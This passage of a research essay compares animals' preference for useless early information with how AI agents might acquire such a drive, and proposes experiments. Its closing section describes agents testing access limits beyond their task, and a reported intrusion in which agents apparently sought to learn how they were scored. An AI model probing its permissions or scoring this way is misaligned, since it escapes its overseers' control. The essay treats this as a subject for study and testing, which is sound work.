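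The foraging model can accommodate the rats if a rat counts a fraction *f* of the wait after bad news, where a starling counts none of it. If handling time is zero, a rat choosing between a cued option that leads to food 20 per cent of the time and an uncued one that does so 50 per cent of the time should prefer the cued option only if *f* is below 0.25. If the cued option leads to food 40 per cent of the time, a fifth less often than the uncued one, *f* can be as high as 0.67. Any value between 0.25 and 0.67 fits the rats. Ajuwon and colleagues note in their review that later work on pigeons has extended the original model to cover differences between species. Each such addition makes the model harder to refute.

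The findings about stakes are the best evidence that the preference is related to usefulness. Suppose an animal could leave after the cue and get a reward of 0.5 elsewhere. In the 50/50 offer from the 2024 study, the cue would let it avoid the poor outcome half the time, for an average gain of 0.25. In the 25/50/25 offer, it would avoid the poor outcome only a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.125. The cue that monkeys and people preferred would therefore be twice as useful. Selection for usefulness would produce this preference, but so would savouring.

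Each account also implies that earlier news is more useful, because it leaves more time to act, prevents more wasted waiting or helps more with credit assignment. In the foraging formula, the advantage of Info approaches zero as the wait becomes very short relative to the handling time.

The foraging and learning explanations differ on bad news. Only bad news is useful to a foraging animal, because after good news it just stays where it is. Both kinds are useful for learning, because an animal learns as much about an action from a failure as from a success. Starlings and rats learned to prefer Info when its only cue was bad news, but pigeons in older experiments would not work for bad news alone, and people tend to prefer news about gains to news about losses.

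| What varies | Inherited bonus | Fuel for learning | Foraging rate | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Pays up to a limit | Pays up to a limit | Lost food doesn't matter | Starlings give up 80%; rats give up 20% but not 60% |
| Training | Preference lasts | Fades, unless inborn | Lasts once the animal knows the cues | Lasts for thousands of trials in monkeys |
| Stakes | Rises with the spread | Rises with the spread | Rises with what leaving would save | Rises with the spread in monkeys and people |
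| Timing | Earlier is better | Earlier is better | Earlier is better | Earlier is better in birds and mammals |
| Bad news | Welcome | Welcome | The useful part | Enough for starlings and rats, but not pigeons |
| Age | Stronger in the young, if it can change | Stronger in the young | No effect | Unknown |
| Species | Depends on limits and habitat | All that learn from predictions | Those that can leave a poor prospect | Birds and mammals so far, but not goldfish |

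Age could be the most useful factor to test. A young animal has more to learn and more life left in which to use it, but an animal of any age loses the same amount by waiting for food that isn't coming. Ajuwon and colleagues report that almost nothing is known about how the preference develops. They suggest testing common cuttlefish, which live for only about two years, so researchers could follow them from youth to old age. Young and old animals would need the same amount of training, because inexperience with the task can also weaken the preference.

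The goldfish don't fit the foraging model easily either. They swam away after the "no food" colour, as the model assumes. With equal chances of food and negligible handling time, the Info side should then have seemed twice as good to them. An inherited bonus can explain the goldfish, but only because it could explain almost any species. Goldfish may have lived where early information rarely helped, or a bonus may not relieve the limits they have, but no one has measured either possibility.

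### Why the bonus is too easy to fit

The most serious weakness of the optimal reward account is its flexibility. The optimal reward depends on the agent, its possible rewards and its environments, and we know none of these precisely for a wild ancestor. If monkeys had avoided information, a theorist could have explained that too, by pointing to the simulated bird whose best reward kept it out of the dark room. To show that a bonus was optimal for early primates, someone would have to measure their limits and environments first, then derive the bonus from those measurements.

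The optimal reward account doesn't by itself predict a specific amount of reward that an animal will give up for a cue. Suppose an animal can't tell useful cues from useless ones, a fraction *u* of the cues it meets are useful, and each useful one raises its intake by *g* on average. It should then give up as much as *ug* for any cue. The researchers' example monkey gave up 16 per cent of its expected reward. That fits the account if one cue in five is useful and raises intake by 80 per cent, but also if four in five are useful and each raises it by 20 per cent. The fuel argument doesn't predict a specific amount either.

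For an even chance of a reward or nothing, and with no handling time, the foraging model predicts that an animal should accept the Info option until it yields only half as much reward as the alternative. Giving up half is close to one estimate for mice, but it is about three times the 16 per cent given up in the monkey experiment. The model would predict 16 per cent only if handling the reward took more than four times as long as waiting for it, which is implausible for a sip of juice. The comparison is rough, because the monkeys' offers often had small prizes in place of nothing, but no account would have predicted a figure near 16 per cent.

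The preference could also be a by-product of savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to a reward. Suppose animals savour food because the pleasure keeps them waiting beside a meal that is slow to arrive. If surprise heightens this pleasure, they will choose early news even though selection never favoured information-seeking itself. They would care about stakes and timing just as the optimal reward account predicts. Savouring explains the bias towards good news more naturally, because selection for useful information gives no general reason to prefer news of gains, and news of losses is often more urgent.

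Defenders of the bonus also have to explain why it is so selective. Monkeys adjust how much they give up for the cue according to the spread of rewards and how early the cue comes, yet even after thousands of trials they don't learn that it is useless. A possible answer is that spread and timing are part of the prediction the animal is already making, while usefulness depends on every choice it might face later. Ajuwon and colleagues similarly argue that curiosity motivates animals to learn even when they can't compute what the information will be worth. This is reasonable, but a monkey could notice that a cue has never helped it without computing anything about the distant future.

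### Changing the limit itself

The optimal reward account makes its most distinctive prediction about the animal's limits. If a bonus makes up for a weak memory, an agent with a good memory should need a smaller bonus. Most experiments so far have varied the reward, the cue or the wait rather than these limits.

A foraging game played over several weeks could test this in people. Half the players would have to remember where they had searched, while the others would see a record on the screen. Within each half, early cues would help some players find food and would be useless to the rest. The experimenters would match the four groups for total winnings and how often they got good news. Everyone would then do the standard task with new colours and no record, and would have to pay to see the cue.

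If people adjust their information bonus to their needs, the players who both had to rely on memory and found the cues useful should pay the most. Players with the on-screen record should pay less even if their cues were just as useful, provided that the record reduced their need for a bonus. The experimenters would have to check this first by simulating players with and without the record. Savouring and conditioned reinforcement give no reason to expect the record to matter, since all the groups would have had equally good news. The results of Dubey and Griffiths suggest that people's curiosity can adjust to a new environment, although the answers in their model are useful.

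The same design could vary the other limits by showing players the consequences of each move several steps ahead, revealing more of the map, or marking which earlier action had earned each reward. If only the last aid reduced how much players would give up for the information, that would favour the fuel argument over a general bonus.

A difference between the groups would be strong evidence for the account, but the lack of one would not refute it, since natural selection may have made the bonus innate. To test that version, experimenters would have to breed a fast-breeding animal for many generations, keeping some lines where early cues help them find food and others where the same cues are useless. They would then raise young from both sets of lines in identical conditions and offer them the standard task. If selection can produce the bonus, young from the lines that found the cues useful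 should give up more food for the cue.

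## Would trained AI systems acquire a similar motive?

Breeding animals for many generations in a world where early cues are useless would be slow. AI agents are easier to experiment on, because a researcher can choose the world an agent trains in, inspect the reward it learns from and copy it after training.

An agent could come to seek information it cannot use in three ways. Designers could write an information bonus into its reward. An automated search for a good internal reward could produce such a bonus without anyone planning it. Or the agent could learn only from the reward its designers set, with no added bonus, and pick up a habit of gathering information because information usually helped it during training.

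Many current agents run on language models, which first learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them further, often with reinforcement learning, to do tasks well. This training directly adjusts the model's policy, its rule for choosing what to do next, whereas evolution has to work largely through what an animal finds rewarding. A monkey's internal reward also operates throughout its life, while a released language model usually stops learning and receives no reward. The rewards used in training then affect its behavior only through the tendencies they produced.

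### A bonus written in by designers

Engineers can give an agent an information bonus directly by rewarding it for finding new things. This can go wrong, as the noisy television example shows. Researchers have also written "curiosity" bonuses for language models, but many of these reward something other than information.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a method that gives a model a bonus for writing responses to which it assigns a low probability. *Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that rewards less common words. Such bonuses encourage varied writing, which can stop a model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. They don't reward the model for finding out anything about the world, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on them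 to give up reward to get news early.

Other systems come closer to the animal case. As Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, WorldLLM keeps a set of written hypotheses about how its environment will respond. It gets no outside reward and chooses actions using signals such as how badly the hypotheses predict the result. AutoDiscovery has a language model judge how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data. The change in that judgment is the reward that guides its search for further hypotheses, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can use the finding.

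The lesson from the simulated birds and the food example applies most directly to systems like these, because the bonus still operates when they are in use. A bonus that helps a weak planner can trap a stronger one, so designers would have to recheck it whenever they improved the underlying model. If a bonus operates only during training, the released model no longer receives it but may still have a habit of looking for information. A later test would measure that habit, not the size of the original bonus.

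### A reward found by search

Singh and colleagues found their internal rewards by trying thousands of candidates. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues made the search much more efficient in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their internal reward was itself a neural network, which could take into account everything that had happened so far in the agent's lifetime. One learning process ran inside another:

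$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta) \qquad\qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta+\beta\,\nabla_\eta F$$

Here *θ* is the agent's policy and *η* is the reward network. *J* is the internal reward the agent expects, and *F* is the designer reward over the agent's lifetime. In the inner process, the agent changes its policy to get more internal reward. In the outer process, the researchers work out how a small change in the reward network would have altered the agent's learning, and adjust the network to raise *F*. *α* and *β* set the size of the steps in these two processes.

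In one test, a goal was hidden in a set of rooms and stayed in the same place for an agent's whole lifetime. The learned reward drove new agents to search the rooms and, once they had found the goal, to keep returning to it. In another, agents could collect three kinds of object whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. The learned reward encouraged them to try the two kinds that might be worth having and to avoid the third, which never was. When the values changed at a predictable time partway through a lifetime, the reward made agents less settled in their choices shortly before the change. The rewards also helped agents that had different movement controls or learned by a different method.

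So an outer search can produce something like an information bonus without a designer asking for one. But this bonus was more selective than the monkeys' preference. It faded once an agent had found what it needed, and it didn't encourage trying objects that were never worth having. A reward network that can recognise useless cues should learn not to reward them if the search includes enough of them. A trained agent would value useless information as the animals do only if its reward network is too crude to tell useless cues from useful ones, or if the search never includes useless cues.

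Later work broadened the search. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms* (2020), Ferran Alet and colleagues searched through short programs that compute a curiosity bonus and found some that also worked in environments quite different from the one used in the search. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues searched for the learning rule instead of the reward.

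Running this kind of search on a large language model would take a lot of computing power, because each candidate reward needs a long stretch of training. But developers do something similar by hand when they try different rewards and training tasks and keep those that produce the best models. If models that gather more information do better on their tests, developers will tend to keep rewards that encourage it.

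### A habit left over from training

An agent needs no bonus at all to learn that looking things up pays. Suppose it looks something up with probability *π*, which depends on a single adjustable number *θ* through the same S-shaped curve used earlier for choices. Each look costs *c*. In a fraction *u* of cases it raises the score by *g*, and otherwise it does nothing. Writing *J* now for the expected score, training pushes *θ* in proportion to

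$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\pi(1-\pi)\,(ug-c)$$

If the agent treats all cases alike and *ug* is greater than *c*, it will look more and more often, even when looking is useless. An animal that can't tell useful cues from useless ones faces the same trade-off, except that training has given the agent a habit of looking rather than a taste for information.

A more capable agent may recognise the cases where information is useless and learn about them separately. In those cases *g* is zero, so the push becomes −*π*(1 − *π*)*c*, where *c* is the penalty for looking. Any penalty makes the habit die out in those cases, but without one the push is zero, and a habit carried over from useful cases can persist. We should therefore expect useless looking mainly in agents whose training never penalised it. Such a habit might disappear as soon as an agent faces a penalty, whereas monkeys kept giving up reward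 to see the cue over thousands of trials.

Language models could also acquire the tendency by imitating human writing, a source that animals lack. Their training data includes many accounts of people who open exam results at once, check the score of a finished match or ask a doctor for news that won't change the treatment. A model that predicts what a person would do may choose to find out early, whether or not its later training rewarded seeking information.

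### Could a capable system simply calculate?

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a very capable system does not need to enjoy discovery in order to investigate things. It can estimate how useful a piece of information will be and gather it when the expected benefit justifies the resources required, as Good's ideal chooser does.

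Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system could get the benefits of curiosity without enjoying discovery, even though no one can calculate the value of a surprise in advance. The system could study past cases in which curiosity led to something useful, and adopt a policy of checking certain kinds of oddity when checking takes little effort. If a curious person might find treasure by investigating an odd patch of dirt, the system would dig there too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding a love of discovery to such a system with giving people a drug that makes them love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to, and might get less done if they came to enjoy it for its own sake.

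Their argument is about superintelligence, and they don't claim that every AI will work this way. They accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, and that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about information.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument. In a reply that applies the optimal reward account to AI, one reader expected powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default. The reader wrote that a superintelligent system could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but it first has to become superintelligent, and a curiosity drive is an effective way to supplement the reward of a system that is still learning.

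Another reader doubted that AI systems need the drive even while they are learning. Each kitten has to learn to hunt from scratch, but developers can copy everything one robot has learned into the next. Robots in a fleet can also share their experience and learn from records of people taking risks. Each robot might even be incurious, sticking to one hypothesis until it succeeds or fails, while the shared model learns from all of them. An agent trained in many varied worlds might also learn the best order in which to investigate things, and so look curious without valuing information itself.

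These replies don't settle what happens to a drive that a system acquires while becoming capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think the system might replace the drive with a calculation, because the calculation is more efficient. But they also argue that an AI devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to give up that goal, since giving it up would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would want to keep valuing it, and only an AI that valued discovery as a means to something else would drop the drive.

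Calculation doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore useless news either. *The Curious Language Model* presents CuriosiTree, a method that helps a language model choose among ways of gathering information that use resources, by estimating how much information each will provide. This works well if the information is about the decision the model has to make. But, as with the noisy television, an agent can gain information that doesn't help it decide. An agent that valued every bit of information would spend resources on useless news because of how it calculated, even if it had no separate taste for discovery.

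### Agents that ignored the answer

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the complete solution to each task where an agent was likely to come across it, then recorded whether the agent found the solution and whether it acted on it.

In Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer, the researchers left the solution in the agent's working folder, in a file named "solution". Agents came across the file in 79 to 81 per cent of runs, depending on the model, but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps to do everyday jobs, the help text for one command read "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5 per cent of runs with the model gpt-oss-120b, which used the command in 0.5 per cent.

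The agents are unlikely to have avoided the file because they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another language model to check what agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, and in most cases the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution. Training against cheating could still affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. When the researchers put the solution in the agents' instructions, agents used it and solved far more tasks.

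gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 37 per cent of runs when it had a larger reasoning budget, up from 11 per cent, and the increase wasn't due to finding the file more often. Taking away a special tool for editing files also made agents more likely to use a solution they had found. The researchers suggest that agents with the tool start editing straight away instead of looking around first.

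Training seems to matter too. A model fine-tuned (given extra training) on AppWorld's own tasks used the AppWorld solution in 3.7 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for a copy fine-tuned on more varied tasks. Engländer and colleagues think the cause may be that computers in training examples nearly always respond as the agent expects, so the agent learns to look for particular information and use it, but not to notice anything else. They tried three kinds of extra training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a task, but none helped.

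These results are evidence against a strong, general information bonus in these models, since an agent that valued information for its own sake should at least have opened the file. They fit a narrower habit of getting whatever information the current plan requires. But the models date from 2025, and more capable ones may behave differently.

The planted solutions were very useful and took almost no effort to read, so the experiment is nearly the reverse of the standard task, in which monkeys gave up juice for information they couldn't use. These agents passed up information that would have solved their problem. An agent could conceivably make both mistakes, giving up rewards for useless information and also neglecting useful information.

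### Is "curiosity" the right word?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling current language-model agents curious. Once released, such a model always turns the same input into the same set of probabilities for the next word. An agent can collect observations and add them to its input, but the model itself doesn't learn from them. On their definition, a curious agent has to meet four conditions:

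1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions as it acts.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It retains what it has learned after the original observations have left its input.

They add a fifth condition for what they call open-ended curiosity, which is that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate. They consider WorldLLM an example of a system that meets the first four.

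Language models predict better as their input grows, a process called in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that a current agent still doesn't choose actions for what it will learn from them, and that it loses the improvement when the input is cleared. They add that if a model does its predicting somewhere inside its network, its curiosity hasn't been shown, but it hasn't been ruled out either.

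This definition doesn't settle whether an agent would give up reward for information it cannot use. A well-trained monkey that chooses the Info option learns nothing that improves its next prediction, so its choice wouldn't meet the third condition either. Similarly, a model that no longer learns could have a fixed tendency to give up reward for every cue on offer.

Their proposed test of the third condition is more helpful. The experimenter offers an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task, checks whether it prefers the more informative one, and then removes the internal signal thought to cause the preference. This is similar to the 2009 monkey task, and neither requires the subject to give up reward for the information.

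### Questions that cost nothing

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a language model's interest in useless information. They showed models words with missing letters, such as "A\_ \_I\_A\_LE", and asked for a guess. The models could then ask to see the answer, though doing so had no effect on any reward. Overall, the models showed a strong tendency to seek information. But their apparent curiosity often changed with the wording of the prompt, and the researchers attribute it to imitation of human data and to safety training, not to a drive of the models' own.

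The models' questionnaire answers also indicated curiosity. On a seven-point scale for joy in exploring, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the maximum of 7 every time, while people averaged about 5. These self-ratings are weak evidence of curiosity, because a model can learn from human writing that curiosity is admirable.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions that chat assistants asked in four collections of conversations. Only 17 to 28 per cent were classed as curiosity-oriented, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Many of the others asked for details of the task or whether to continue. The range doesn't describe models alone, because people wrote the assistant's side of one collection. The researchers use "curiosity" only for observable behaviour. Many of the questions they count as curious are meant to make the user think, and the model may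 have no interest in the answer.

*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compares questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote when told to write as if they came from a particular country. The models' questions varied less between countries and most resembled those from Western countries. This shows how well models imitate human curiosity, but nobody answered the models' questions, so the models had no information to gain.

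In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing between two options. The cards described the options, so reading them could improve the choice. The instructions don't mention a charge for opening a card.

| Study | What the agent could find out | Could it use the information? | Price |
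|---|---|---|---|
| Engländer and colleagues | The solution to its task | Yes | A command or two |
| Wang and colleagues | The answer to a word puzzle | Not for any reward | None |
| Borah and colleagues | A user's reply | Often | None measured |
| Borah, Jin and Mihalcea | Nothing | – | None |
| *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* | Facts about two options | Yes | None, but a limit on cards |

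None of these studies measures how much an agent will give up for information it cannot use. The word puzzle comes closest, but a model only had to ask for the answer, so asking doesn't show that it would give up anything to see it.

### Giving an AI agent the standard task

No one appears to have published a version of the standard task with fees for a language-model agent. It would be fairly easy to build:

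1. The agent calls one of two tools with meaningless names. Either call enters it in a lottery that pays 20 or 80 credits with equal probability.
2. The tool returns a code. The Info tool's code shows which prize is coming, and the NoInfo tool's code is random.
3. The agent does several steps of routine work unrelated to the lottery.
4. A message announces the prize and pays the credits, whichever tool the agent called.

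To charge a fee of 5 credits, the experimenter would lower both of the Info tool's prizes by 5, which leaves the spread between them unchanged. The experimenter would try many fees and fit the same S-shaped curve as for people and monkeys to estimate how much the agent would pay for the code. If the estimate were 5 credits, the agent would be giving up 10 per cent of the average prize. Some lotteries should pay exactly 50 credits every time, like the safe offers in the 2024 study.

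The hardest part is finding a reward that works like juice. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment in which seven language models expressed consistent preferences between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would bring about one of these outcomes if their essay or translation won a competition. No model did reliably better work for an outcome it had said it preferred, although all of them could improve when told to try harder. An agent might likewise say that it prefers 80 credits to 20 even if the credits have no influence on its behaviour elsewhere.

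One remedy is to let credits buy extra attempts at a later job for which the agent gets a real score. That job should begin only after every prize has been announced, so that learning about a prize early can't help the agent plan. The experimenter should also check that the agent works harder when good work earns credits. A cleaner but more expensive remedy is to train the agent in the experiment, with the credits as its reward.

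Halfway through the test, the two tools should swap roles, because language models may favour a particular name or the first item on a list, just as some mice favoured one port. After the swap, a few trials should offer only one tool, so that the agent can learn what has changed. An agent that wants information should then switch to the tool that now provides it. The experimenter should also vary the tools' names and order. A thousand runs of one model are like a thousand trials with one monkey, so the test would need many different models.

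Imitation is harder to rule out. Charging a fee helps, because copying people then lowers the model's payoff. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT and Qwen could choose a safe option in a currency that people tend to prefer. They chose it in 37.5 per cent of runs when doing so did not reduce the expected value, but in only 17.0 per cent when it halved the expected value. Some of those choices may have had other causes, but a model that pays a small fee could still be copying what it has read.

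A better check would be to train copies of one language model differently. One copy would do tasks in which looking things up usually helps. Another would have the same chances to look things up but would rarely benefit. The experimenters would match the total reward, and neither copy would see the lottery until the test. Both copies have read the same human writing, so simple imitation should affect them equally. If the first copy gave up more to get early news, the difference would probably come from what training had taught it about information. The experimenters could also give a third copy a bonus for looking things up, to see whether the bonus leaves a stronger tendency than success at the tasks alone.

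Another test would be to train small agents that have never seen human text in a world where cues usually help. If they learned to give up reward for useless cues, imitation of people could not be the reason. Researchers could also vary the wording of the choice they give a language model. If the model gives up reward for useless information when the options are called "find out now" and "keep it secret", but not when the tools have meaningless names, it is probably imitating human text.

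### Keeping agents within their task

If an agent did value information it could not use, its users would first notice waste. It might spend money or computing time checking the progress of a job it could no longer change, or keep reading files after it had enough to finish. More seriously, it would have a reason to test the limits on its access to information, such as which files it may open and which systems it may query, even when crossing them would not help with its task. Many of the limits on an agent's work are of this kind.

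Developers could weaken such a habit by penalizing each look during training, which would raise *c* in the formula for the learned habit. But if the agent can't tell useful cases from useless ones, the penalty also discourages looking that would have helped. Engländer and colleagues found that the prompts that made agents most likely to use the planted solutions also produced the best results on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make agents investigate more, and little reason to penalize them for it.

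An agent that gives up nothing for information it cannot use might still go beyond the limits of its task, because useful information can also lie outside them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that agents involved in a real intrusion seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored. That motive may be instrumental, since an agent that knows how the scoring works can often raise its score. An experimenter could distinguish it from wanting the information for its own sake by offering agents a look at the scoring rules only after the final score was fixed and no further test was coming. An agent that wanted the rules only to raise its score would then give up nothing to see them.

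The fee in the standard task measures how much an agent will spend, which may not predict whether it will break a rule. Experimenters could test this by offering the early code for free but telling the agent that it doesn't have permission to read it. An agent that pays several credits for a permitted code might never open a forbidden one. A test with fees alone would also miss any agent that refuses to pay even one credit but would ignore the rule.
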